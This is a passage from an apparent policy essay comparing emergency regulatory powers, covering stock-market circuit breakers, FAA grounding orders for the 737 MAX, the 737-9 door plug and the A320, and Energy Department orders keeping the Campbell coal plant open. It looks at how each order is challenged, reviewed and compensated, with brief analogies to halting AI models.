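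By the end of the year, the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, had concluded that the ban's costs appeared to outweigh its benefits and that the commission "would not do it again" (24/7 Wall St., *SEC’s Cox Looks Back In Anger*, 2008). He also said that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke had put him under intense pressure. According to Wrightson's *Christopher Cox*, which reproduces parts of a Washington Post interview, they told him that banks could fail if he did not act at once. The statute's limits on duration ended the ban quickly, but they could not stop a reluctant official from issuing the order.

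### Circuit breakers

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%, as Connault recounts in *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady concluded that orders had overwhelmed the market and in effect halted it anyway, and that exchanges should plan their halts in advance. The exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers in 1988. A pause gives brokers time to get new instructions from clients, or more money to cover the clients' losses, according to *Critical Market Crashes*. But it also prevents some people from selling when they most need to.

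The first thresholds were set in points. A 250-point fall in the Dow stopped trading for an hour, and a 400-point fall stopped it for two. In 1988 these were falls of 12% and 19%, but the index roughly tripled over the next eight years, so the same point falls became much smaller in percentage terms. The exchanges shortened the halts in 1996 and raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997.

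On 27 October 1997 the Dow was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., a fall of only 4.54%, and trading stopped for half an hour. After it resumed, the index dropped another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff noted that the market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945 and found little sign that buyers had disappeared. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges prepared at the SEC's request, says that the two thresholds, 350 and 550 points, were probably too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have encouraged people to sell. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentage thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

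These thresholds turned out to be too high. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without triggering a halt. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules allowed no halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. and the worst of the crash came just after that. Since 2012 the exchanges have used lower thresholds and allowed the shorter halts until 3:25 p.m. They now measure falls from the previous day's close in the S&P 500, a broader index of 500 large companies.

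On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 closed at about 2,741.38. The thresholds for the next day, which People's Pundit Daily (2020) published, were therefore:

| Level | Fall | In points | Index value | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 191.90 | 2,549.48 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 2 | 13% | 356.38 | 2,385.00 | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 3 | 20% | 548.28 | 2,193.10 | Market closes for the day |

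The index fell below the Level 1 threshold of 2,549.48 at 9:35:44 a.m. on 12 March, and trading stopped until 9:50:44. Prices recovered somewhat after the halt, then fell again, and the index closed down 9.5% at around 2,481, nearly 100 points above Level 2. There was no second halt because Level 1 can stop the market only once a day.

### Limits on single shares

Market-wide breakers would not have prevented the strangest trades of the flash crash. About 14% of securities fell much further than the market, and some sold for a penny. The SEC responded with circuit breakers for individual shares. It began replacing them in 2012 with Limit Up-Limit Down, which became permanent in 2019.

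The system blocks trades outside a price band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during the main part of the day. If the price stays at the edge for 15 seconds, the share's home exchange pauses trading in it for five minutes. The band moves with the price, so a share can still fall a long way over an hour, but it can't drop to a penny in a few seconds when there are no buyers for a large sell order.

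*Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (Mizuta and Yagi, 2023) simulated a market in which mistaken orders push down the price of one share. A price limit, which bans trades beyond a certain price, and a circuit breaker, which pauses trading, worked about equally well when their settings matched, but the price limit did worse if it applied over a shorter time than orders took to expire. The simulation covers only mistaken orders, so it provides little evidence about falls caused by real bad news.

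### The four halts of March 2020

Level 1 has stopped the market on four days, all of them within two weeks at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

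The system itself worked. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The futures exchange CME was the weakest part, because its staff halted trading by hand after hearing about each breach on a conference call. That took about a minute, during which traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts. Options exchanges also cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began.

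It is harder to establish whether the halts calmed the market. The Working Group compared the four days with halts to January 2020 and to the other trading days between late February and 1 May. Quoted prices were more volatile than usual on those four days but settled soon after trading resumed. The combined number of shares in the opening and reopening auctions was close to normal for an opening in January, so the halts had not driven buyers away. The group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

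The comparison doesn't include a day when the market fell 7% and trading continued. Trading is often most volatile in the first few minutes of the day, so prices might have settled just as quickly without a halt. The exchanges that made the comparison, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, had also designed the rules, so they had an interest in the answer. The World Federation of Exchanges, the industry's international body, also studied the four halts using detailed trading data and judged circuit breakers effective, but it has much the same interest.

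### Does a threshold attract selling?

The main objection to fixed thresholds is that traders who expect a halt may sell before it, which pushes the price towards the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) attributes it to traders' fear that buyers will disappear and leave them unable to sell their shares.

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing model a market in which optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. If a fall closes the market for the day, the optimists cannot sell to limit their losses, so they cannot safely carry those debts through the closure. They sell beforehand, and the price drops to what the pessimists are willing to pay. A breaker on falling prices therefore lowers prices, makes them more volatile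 and raises the chance of reaching the threshold. The model shows that this magnet effect can arise even when all investors act rationally, but it cannot show how large the effect is in a real market. It also assumes a closure for the rest of the day, and the incentive to sell before a 15-minute pause is presumably much weaker.

China's experience fits the theory well. From 1 January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large Chinese companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. On both days the loss grew from 5% to 7% within minutes of trading resuming, as one would expect if traders were racing to get out. The regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January. But this is only two days, Chinese shares were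 already falling, and people may simply have been panicking. Like the American thresholds of 1997, the Chinese ones were close together, and the second closed the market for the day.

There are more data on price limits for individual shares and contracts, but *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews the research and finds no consensus. One study of 439 Taiwanese shares in 2000 found a magnet effect for both rising and falling prices, and another found one in Korea. But in American Treasury bond futures, prices tended to turn back as they approached the limit. It is unclear how much these findings apply to a halt of the whole market, since a trader who cannot sell one share can still sell others.

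The Chinese episode worried American regulators' advisers, and in 2016 an SEC advisory subcommittee recommended raising the 7% threshold back to 10%. The Working Group later disagreed, citing data from March 2020. On 11 March the S&P 500 was at one point down 6.07% but recovered without reaching 7%. On 16 March it was down 12.18% but did not reach the 13% threshold. The group argued that if the thresholds drew prices towards them, the index would have fallen far enough to reach them on those days. The only member who had also sat on the advisory subcommittee came to agree with the group.

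This evidence is fairly weak because it rests on where prices stopped, not on whether selling sped up near the threshold. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, after futures prices had fallen sharply overnight, which left hardly any time for a magnet effect. 18 March was the only day the index drifted down to the 7% threshold over a couple of hours. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, where the theory predicts the strongest effect.

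### No appeal, no finding, no payment

Nobody can appeal against a circuit breaker while it is in force. Before each trading day a computer calculates the three thresholds from the previous close, and from 9:30 a.m. it checks the index against them every second. The halt depends only on how far the index has fallen, so traders have no official to persuade, and a 15-minute halt would end before a judge could consider a challenge.

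They can object earlier, when the exchanges write the rule. The New York Stock Exchange applied in July 2021 to make the current circuit breakers permanent, and the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2021) invited comments from anyone interested. By then the exchanges had run the rules as a pilot for nine years.

Market-wide halts also apply equally to every share and every trader, and involve no finding against anyone. The SEC's suspension of Canadian Javelin, by contrast, implied that something was wrong with the company, so the company and its shareholders had good reason to want a hearing.

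Nobody gets compensation either. Traders keep their shares during a halt and can sell them soon afterwards, sometimes at a higher price. On 9 March 2020 the index rose shortly after trading resumed, but on 18 March it fell further. American courts have also generally protected exchanges from damages claims over their regulatory decisions.

These arrangements probably depend on the halts being short and on everyone trusting the index, and it is far from clear that any measurement of an AI model could be trusted as much. Traders have been less tolerant of longer halts. An American circuit breaker has closed the market for the rest of the day only once, in October 1997, and the exchanges raised the thresholds within six months.

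## Aircraft: grounding orders, 2019 to 2025

A grounded aircraft usually stays on the ground until someone has found and fixed the defect, whereas a stock market reopens after a 15-minute halt even if no one knows why prices fell. Aviation regulators therefore have to decide what counts as a fix as well as when to stop flights. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes these decisions. It can ground a whole type of aircraft with an airworthiness directive, which is a kind of safety rule, or with an emergency order.

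### Airworthiness directives

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Airworthiness Directives* part, the FAA issues a directive when it finds an unsafe condition in a product, such as an aircraft or engine, that is likely to exist or develop in other products of the same type design. The directive sets out the required inspections, repairs or operating limits. An operator that has not complied breaks the law each time it flies the affected aircraft.

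The FAA normally publishes a proposed directive and takes public comments before adopting it. Like other agencies, it can skip that step for "good cause", when notice and comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". FAA guidance (2016) distinguishes directives that follow a proposal, directives that the agency adopts at once and takes comments on afterwards, and emergency directives. The FAA sends an emergency directive straight to the owners and operators it knows of. The directive binds them on receipt and everyone else once it is published. It is legally a rule, although it functions as an emergency order.

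Anyone may propose an alternative method of compliance with a directive, or a different deadline, that would provide an acceptable level of safety. An airline can use the alternative only once the responsible FAA manager approves it. This option is routine in aviation, whereas Califano had to improvise something similar when he let a few patients keep taking phenformin.

A grounded aircraft may have to fly to a hangar before anyone can repair it. Some airlines have standing permission for such flights, and the FAA can give others a special flight permit, often called a ferry permit. The FAA can attach conditions to the permit, or refuse it if it decides the aircraft cannot make the flight safely.

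### The emergency order power

The FAA's other power comes from 49 U.S.C. 46105(c), *Regulations and orders*. The head of the FAA can issue an order immediately, with or without notice, if they believe that an emergency exists and that air safety requires immediate action. Congress exempted these orders from the Administrative Procedure Act's ordinary procedures, so the FAA does not have to show good cause for skipping them. The FAA must immediately begin a proceeding about the emergency and give it priority when practicable.

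The statute sets no time limit on a grounding order, which lasts as long as its own terms provide or until another order replaces it. Since *Sloan*, the SEC has had ten days to find a longer-term remedy after suspending trading in a share, while the FAA only has to start looking for one.

### Two ways to challenge the FAA

An airline challenges an order against a whole aircraft type directly in a federal court of appeals. Under 49 U.S.C. 46110, *Judicial review*, anyone with a substantial interest in the order has 60 days to file. The court can stay the order for good cause after reasonable notice to the FAA. It must accept the FAA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

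Good cause sounds easier to show than the four *Nken* factors, although judges would probably consider much the same things. It is easier to show than the standard for staying the SEC's orders. But the statute gives the court no deadline, and the court normally considers only objections that the challenger has already raised with the FAA. That restriction matters less in an emergency, because an airline that had no chance to object has a good reason for not raising its objections earlier.

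A faster route exists for people and companies whose certificates the FAA wants to change, suspend or revoke. Pilots, airlines, repair stations and manufacturers all hold certificates, and they can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency that also investigates accidents. Under this part of the U.S. Code, 49 U.S.C. 44709, an appeal automatically stays the FAA's order unless the FAA tells the Board that an emergency requires it to take effect at once. The timetable in an emergency, which NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals* sets out for certificate holders, is tight:

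- The holder has 2 days after receiving the order to ask the Board to review whether there is an emergency.
- The Board must rule on that request within 5 days. If it finds no emergency, the order is stayed.
- The holder has 10 days to appeal against the order itself.
- The hearing must be complete within 30 days, unless the holder gives up the accelerated timetable.
- The Board must make its final decision within 60 days of the appeal.

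Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the NTSB judge who made the five-day ruling held no hearing, assumed that the FAA's factual allegations were true, and decided only whether they justified acting immediately. A pilot who had been falsely accused had to wait for the full hearing to dispute the facts. In 2003 the NTSB decided that nobody could appeal the ruling to the full Board, partly because five days left little time for another review. Even so, the test gave certificate holders more protection than before. Until Congress added it in 2000, the FAA could put an order into immediate effect simply by telling the Board that there was an emergency.

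This route rarely helps against a fleet grounding, because the FAA usually bans flights but leaves certificates in place, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### The 737 MAX, March 2019 to November 2020

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handles. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushes the nose down when the aircraft flies at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The original version could push the nose down repeatedly because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

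On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA did not ground the type, but on 7 November it issued an emergency directive that changed the flight manual to tell pilots what to do if the aircraft kept pushing its nose down. The following month an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. Congressional investigators made that figure public a year later. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

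The FAA, which had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, was among the last regulators to ground it. On 11 March 2019 it sent foreign regulators a notice, *Continued Airworthiness Notification to the International Community* (2019), about its support for the investigation. China grounded its fleet that day. By 13 March dozens of countries had done the same, including Canada and the members of the European Union, while the FAA kept saying that the aircraft was safe, according to Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019).

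The FAA then reversed its position within a day. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Statement On The Temporary Grounding Of Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2019) attributes the decision to new evidence from the crash site and better satellite data. Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing recommended a suspension to the FAA the same day, while still expressing full confidence in the aircraft.

The FAA could presumably have grounded the 737 MAX on 11 March, two days before it did, because the statute requires only an opinion that an emergency exists and the new type had crashed twice in less than five months. The FAA's defenders can argue that it waited for evidence connecting the crashes, but even the order, *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), found only similarities that raised the possibility of a shared cause. No 737 MAX crashed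 during the delay, so it mainly damaged the FAA's reputation.

The FAA's order banned U.S. airlines from flying the 737 MAX anywhere, and all other operators from flying it in the United States. About 390 were in service worldwide, just over 70 of them with U.S. airlines. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights but not take off again. The FAA could still permit flights without passengers for storage, repairs and testing, and issue experimental certificates so that Boeing could test design changes. The order had no end date. No airline appears to have challenged it in court, perhaps because Boeing supported it and few passengers would have wanted to fly on the plane.

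On 6 August 2020, almost 17 months after the order, the FAA proposed a directive to fix the aircraft, and it issued the final version on 18 November. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required airlines to install new flight-control software, which compares two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. MCAS can act only once each time the sensors detect too steep an angle, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column alone. Airlines also had to install new display software, reroute some wiring, revise the flight manual, test the sensors and make a short flight without passengers. Separately, the FAA required pilots to train in a full flight simulator.

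The FAA withdrew the emergency order in stages (*Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes*, 2020). On 18 November it lifted the ban for newly certified aircraft, which Boeing would build or modify to the corrected design, and for foreign aircraft flying in the United States. For aircraft already in the US fleet, the ban ended two days later, when the FAA published the directive requiring the repairs, leaving no gap in which airlines could legally fly them unrepaired.

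Other governments again made their own decisions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its own directive instead of adopting the American one (EASA, 2020), and cleared the aircraft in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

### The 737-9 door plug, January 2024

Some airlines fit fewer seats in the 737-9, a longer version of the 737 MAX, and so do not need all its emergency exits. On those aircraft, Boeing fills two of the exit openings with panels called door plugs. On 5 January 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 at about 16,000 feet, minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. NTSB investigators later found evidence that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

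The FAA issued an emergency directive the next day. It covered only the 737-9s with door plugs, about 171 aircraft worldwide. An airline could return an aircraft to service after inspecting and correcting it by an FAA-approved method, but no satisfactory method existed yet. The FAA sent Boeing's draft instructions back for revision and asked for the results of 40 inspections before deciding. It approved the final instructions on 24 January, and Alaska Airlines resumed flights with the aircraft two days later.

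A directive that lets aircraft fly again after an approved repair can therefore work much like an open-ended order until the regulator approves one. The FAA had a good reason to wait, since poorly designed inspections could have missed loose bolts, but its order set no deadline for a decision.

### The Airbus A320 software, November 2025

On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 operating as JetBlue flight 1230 suddenly pitched down. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the aircraft's flight-control computers, and that a recent software update had made the computer vulnerable. On 28 November Airbus asked airlines to fix around 6,000 aircraft, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025). EASA then issued an *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025), which gave airlines until each aircraft's first flight on 30 November to make the fix.

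The FAA issued its own directive for American operators the same day and sent the text to all known owners and operators (FAA, 2026). It published the directive in the Federal Register on 5 January 2026, more than five weeks after the directive became binding. This time the manufacturer's home regulator acted first and the others followed, as normally happens in the international system.

EASA's order applied only to A320s carrying a particular version of a computer, much as an order could name one version of an AI model, and the rest kept flying. On most affected aircraft, engineers only had to reinstall the previous software. They could do this between flights in a few hours at most, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025). Some older aircraft needed a different computer. AeroMorning reports that an affected aircraft could make up to three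 flights without passengers to reach a repair base.

The disruption came on a busy travel weekend, but by 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed fixing. In 2026 EASA replaced the emergency directive with a permanent one that clarifies the requirements and offers alternative methods of compliance (EASA, 2026).

### What it took to fly again

| | 737 MAX | 737-9 door plug | A320 |
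|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | FAA emergency order | FAA emergency directive | EASA emergency directive, with an FAA counterpart |
| Issued | 13 March 2019 | 6 January 2024 | 28 November 2025 |
| Aircraft affected | About 390 | About 171 | About 6,000 |
| Needed before carrying passengers | New software, rewiring, tests and pilot training | Inspection and any repairs, by an approved method | Earlier software or a different computer |
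| Time out of service | 20 months in the United States | About three weeks | A few hours for most aircraft |

The largest order was the least disruptive because engineers knew how to restore a safe earlier version. Boeing had no earlier version of MCAS to go back to, so it had to redesign the software. Regulators had to examine the new design as well as the old fault, and that review uncovered other problems, such as wiring that broke the FAA's separation rules.

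The orders also differed in who could end them. An airline could get an A320 flying again by doing the required work, without waiting for another decision from EASA or the FAA. The 737 MAX order kept every aircraft on the ground until the FAA issued a second order. That gave the FAA time to understand a problem it could not define in March 2019, but only outside pressure limited how long the FAA took.

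### Whose data?

The strongest criticism of the 737 MAX's return is that the FAA relied on information from the company whose aircraft had crashed. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), by the majority staff of the House Transportation Committee, blamed the crashes partly on a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". In January 2021 Boeing admitted in an agreement with the US Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived FAA staff about MCAS.

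When the FAA proposed its directive, the families of those who died on the Ethiopian flight, the Turkish regulator and others asked for the data behind it, including Boeing's safety analysis. The FAA refused. It acknowledged that it relies on manufacturers' data, but said that the law forbids it to disclose trade secrets and that manufacturers who feared publication might send it only the minimum. It had published a technical summary of nearly 100 pages, and it cited the detailed comments it received, including 30 on whether two sensors were enough, as proof that the public could take part. Those comments show that outsiders could debate the design, but not that they could check Boeing's test results.

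Flyers Rights, a passenger group, sued for the documents, but in 2023 an opinion by Judge Tatel of the appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the FAA's decision to withhold them (*Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. v. FAA*, Justia).

The FAA's Technical Advisory Board, a kind of panel that might also suit AI models, examined the redesign of MCAS. Its members were FAA specialists who had not worked on the original certification, and experts from the US Air Force, NASA and a government transport research centre. The FAA reports that it resolved, to the board's satisfaction, every finding the board considered necessary for the aircraft's return to service. Regulators from Canada, Brazil and the European Union also joined the FAA in testing the new procedures with airline pilots. These reviews gave more people a reason and an opportunity to catch mistakes, although the board's members worked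 for the American government and the public could not see the data.

The A320 case supports the FAA's argument about manufacturers' cooperation. Airbus took 29 days to trace one incident to a software update and ask for a recall, and a regulator working without the company's engineers would probably have needed much longer. But Airbus had a cheap remedy, and a manufacturer facing a grounding of many months has a stronger incentive to play down what it knows.

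### Who paid

The US government did not compensate airlines for any of these orders. Boeing bore most of the cost of grounding its own aircraft, through warranties, settlements and lost sales. The 737 MAX grounding had cost it billions of dollars before it ended (Levin, 2020, *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says*).

Airlines had to cancel flights and store aircraft they could not use. By the end of 2019 Boeing had set aside about $8.3 billion for concessions to customers, which could include cash, discounts and other help. Southwest, the largest American operator of the type, reached a confidential settlement with Boeing that December and shared about $125 million of the proceeds with its employees. Boeing's January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department required it to pay airlines $1.77 billion, in addition to $500 million for the families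 of the dead and a $243.6 million penalty. After the door plug blew out, Boeing paid Alaska Airlines about $160 million in initial compensation for the first quarter of 2024.

When a commenter objected that airlines might have to pay for the 737 MAX's rewiring, the FAA did not order Boeing to pay, and replied only that Boeing offered warranty remedies for some aircraft. Boeing's settlements with airlines came from contracts, the threat of lawsuits and its wish to keep selling aircraft to the same few customers. Others had less bargaining power. Southwest's pilots' union, for example, sued Boeing over its members' lost pay.

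These arrangements work reasonably well when the manufacturer made the mistake, as Boeing did in both of its cases. They would help an airline much less if the FAA grounded a sound aircraft, because the order would harm the manufacturer too, and the airline would have to seek compensation from the government, which does not normally pay it.

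## The electricity grid: deemed denials and renewed orders, 2020 to 2026

A company that obeys an emergency order on the US electricity grid can seek payment under the statute, funded by electricity customers, while an airline with grounded aircraft has to seek compensation from the manufacturer. Grid orders usually compel a power plant to run, whereas a model halt would forbid a company to run its model. The procedure for challenging them is easier to compare, because it stops an agency from blocking a lawsuit by staying silent. Since May 2025 the US Department of Energy has strained that procedure by ordering old power plants to stay open for 90 days at a time and issuing a new order whenever the last one was about to lapse.

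### The power to make a plant run

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. 824a(c)), enacted in 1935, gives the Secretary of Energy emergency powers in wartime or after the Secretary determines that "an emergency exists". The emergency can result from a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity, of power plants or lines, or of fuel or water for the plants, or "other causes". The Secretary can then order the temporary connections, generation or transmission that the Secretary judges will best meet the emergency, without first giving notice or holding a hearing.

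Obeying such an order used to be risky. In the mid-2000s the owner of a coal plant on the Potomac, near Washington, kept it running under a federal order and still paid a fine for breaking air-pollution limits. Congress amended the section in 2015 so that whatever a company has to do to comply does not count as a violation of environmental law, even if a court later sets the order aside. In exchange, it limited any order that may conflict with an environmental law. The plant may run only during the hours the emergency requires, and the order lapses after 90 days at most. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with no statutory cap on the number of renewals, after consulting the federal agency responsible for the environmental rule. The statute sets no time limit on an order that conflicts with no environmental law, although the connections it requires must be "temporary".

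The statute first leaves the companies to agree terms, including payment. If they can't, the government sets "just and reasonable" terms, including any compensation, the same standard the Act applies to wholesale electricity prices. In practice the plant's owner or the grid operator asks the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent regulator of interstate electricity and gas, to approve a charge. Customers pay the charge rather than the Treasury, because the grid operator bills the utilities that supply homes and businesses, and the utilities pass it on.

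Until 2025 most orders were short and came at a grid operator's request. In February 2021, for example, when a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, the Department of Energy let the state's grid operator run plants above their pollution limits for five days. An order of November 2026 for the mid-Atlantic grid apparently also followed a request from the operator. The department's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026) presents that order as a way to minimise the risk of shortfalls in 13 states and the District of Columbia.

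A separate power, added in 2015 as 16 U.S.C. 824o-1, covers grid security emergencies, such as a cyberattack, electromagnetic pulse, solar storm or physical attack that threatens the grid. The President must first declare the emergency in writing. The Secretary can then order emergency measures, again without notice or a hearing, but each order lapses after 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it only if the President states in writing, every time, that the emergency continues or that the measures are still necessary. FERC must set up a way for companies to recover substantial, prudently incurred costs that they cannot recover through ordinary prices. These limits are much tighter than those in section 202(c), under which one official can renew an order alone. No Secretary appears to have used the 2015 power.

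### When silence counts as an answer

Section 313 of the Federal Power Act (16 U.S.C. 825l) sets out how to challenge an order:

1. Anyone whom the order harms, and who is a party to the proceeding, has 30 days to ask the agency for a rehearing. The request must set out every objection, because a court will normally ignore any that it omits.
2. If the agency does not act on the request within 30 days, the challenger may treat it as denied.
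3. The challenger then has 60 days to petition a federal court of appeals. Nobody can skip the rehearing request and go straight to court.
4. The order stays in force throughout. Neither the request nor the petition suspends it unless the agency or the court specifically orders a stay.

The second step is a deemed denial, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1935. Without it, an agency that can insist on reconsidering its own order before anyone sues could delay the lawsuit indefinitely by never finishing the reconsideration.

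FERC still found a way to delay lawsuits. The Natural Gas Act of 1938, under which it approves pipelines, has almost identical rehearing rules. Requests were often long and technical, and FERC seldom finished within 30 days. So it issued "tolling orders", which granted rehearing only to give it more time. Because FERC had acted, its silence no longer counted as a denial, and challengers could not sue until it ruled on the request, usually months later. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had accepted this practice since 1969.

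The pipeline case that ended FERC's use of tolling orders to delay court review began in February 2017, when FERC approved Atlantic Sunrise, a gas pipeline across Pennsylvania. Homeowners on the route asked for a rehearing, and in March FERC issued a tolling order. While they waited, the pipeline company went to court to take rights to use their land, and in September FERC let construction begin. FERC rejected the homeowners' request in December, ten months after the approval.

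In *Allegheny Defense Project v. FERC* (2020), the full D.C. Circuit held that a tolling order does not stop the 30-day clock. Judge Millett, who had dissented two years earlier in the robocall case, wrote the opinion. She reasoned that the statute lets the agency grant or deny a rehearing request, or change or cancel the order, and that an order that only gives the agency more time does none of these. Once 30 days have passed, the challenger can sue, though FERC can keep working on its reasons until it files the case record with the court. The ruling came too late for the homeowners because the pipeline had been carrying gas since 2018.

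FERC now usually lets the 30 days for acting on a rehearing request run out, issues a notice that the request is denied by operation of law, and gives its reasons later. The Department of Energy does the same with requests to rehear section 202(c) orders. Challengers can therefore get into court on time, but often before the agency has explained its decision.

The Let America Build Act, which John Barrasso introduced in the Senate with Cynthia Lummis in June 2026, would lengthen the wait from 30 days to 60 in both the electricity and the gas statutes. The text in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2026) heads these clauses "tolling order reform", but they would not bring tolling orders back. A regulator could reasonably say that 60 days is a more realistic time to answer a long request. The extra month may not matter much for a pipeline that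 takes years to build, but it would matter a lot for a 90-day emergency order. A challenger who used the full 30 days to write the request could not sue until day 90, when the order lapses.

### The Campbell order, day by day

J.H. Campbell is a large coal-fired plant on Lake Michigan. Its owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on 31 May 2025 and had spent several years arranging replacements. The Michigan Public Service Commission and the Midwest's grid operator, MISO, both approved the plan. They found that the new sources would be reliable, cheaper and less polluting, and would more than replace the lost output. Eight days before the closure, Energy Secretary Chris Wright declared an emergency and ordered MISO and the company to keep the plant available.

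Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organisations challenged the order. Its course can be reconstructed from the ruling and from a court brief that Earthjustice, a law organisation acting for some of the challengers, has published:

| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2025 | 0 | Department issues the order |
| 22 June 2025 | 30 | Last day of the period for requesting a rehearing |
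| 28 July 2025 | 66 | Department gives notice that the requests are denied by operation of law |
| 21 August 2025 | 90 | Order lapses, and a second one replaces it |
| 8 September 2025 | 108 | Department gives its reasons for the denial |
| 15 May 2026 | 357 | Court hears the case |
| 11 September 2026 | 476 | Court rules |

The deemed denial let the challengers sue while the emergency order was still in force. Under the old practice, the department could have issued a tolling order in July, and the challengers would have had to wait for the reasons of 8 September, more than two weeks after the emergency order had lapsed. Being able to sue earlier made little practical difference, because the court then took about a year longer than the order lasted.

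The department took even longer to respond to the challenge to its second order, which it issued on 20 August 2025. The challengers requested a rehearing on 8 September. The Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) came out on 21 January 2026, nine weeks after the second order, like the first, had lapsed.

### What counts as an emergency

The department argued that it alone has the power to decide whether an energy emergency exists, according to Inside Climate News. The statute gives this some support, since it refers to what the Secretary "determines" and to the Secretary's "judgment", and includes the very broad phrase "other causes". It also lists a shortage of power plants, so an official need not wait for a blackout. A practical argument for acting early is that once a plant closes, its workers leave and its owner stops maintaining it, so it may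 not be available when a shortage arrives. The first order relied partly on an assessment by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the industry's reliability body, that the Midwest faced an elevated risk of shortfalls that summer.

The challengers replied that elevated risk in unusually hot weather is an ordinary planning problem, which Michigan and MISO had already dealt with. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration leans on coal power plants to address rising energy demand* quotes a statement by Michigan's attorney general that the department had never before delayed a plant's retirement without a request from the utility or a local government body. The environmental groups, filing as Public Interest Organizations, complained that the fourth order largely "parrots" the three before it and repeats mistakes they had already pointed out.

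They could also point to the politics of the orders. On his first day back in office, President Trump declared a National Energy Emergency, blaming high energy prices on inadequate supply. Yet the declaration left out wind, solar and storage projects (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). That looks more like a preference for certain kinds of power plant than an effort to get electricity from any source. At Campbell, the order kept open a plant whose approved replacements were cheaper. Motive does not settle whether the order was lawful, though, and the court did not need to rely on it.

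At the hearing in May 2026, the judges pressed both sides on how to define an emergency (Rives, 2026). The three D.C. Circuit judges then ruled against the department without dissent in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Judge Pillard wrote that the department can use section 202(c) only if it points to a danger of serious harm from a lack of electricity and it, rather than the states, has to act at once.

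Most of the court's reasoning concerns who is responsible for power plants. States have regulated them for almost a century, and the Federal Power Act preserved that role. Of the two subsections before 202(c), the first lets utilities pool their planning voluntarily, and the second lets FERC order connections or sales of power if a state or utility asks. The court read the emergency power in 202(c) as a last resort after those two, for when the states, their utilities and the grid operators are unable or unwilling to respond. On the department's reading, the Secretary could pick preferred power sources in any state and order them to run, without the checks in state planning. The court also warned that this reading "invites frequent federal interventions" and threatens the stability of the energy market, according to Howland (2026), in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant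 retirement as overstep*.

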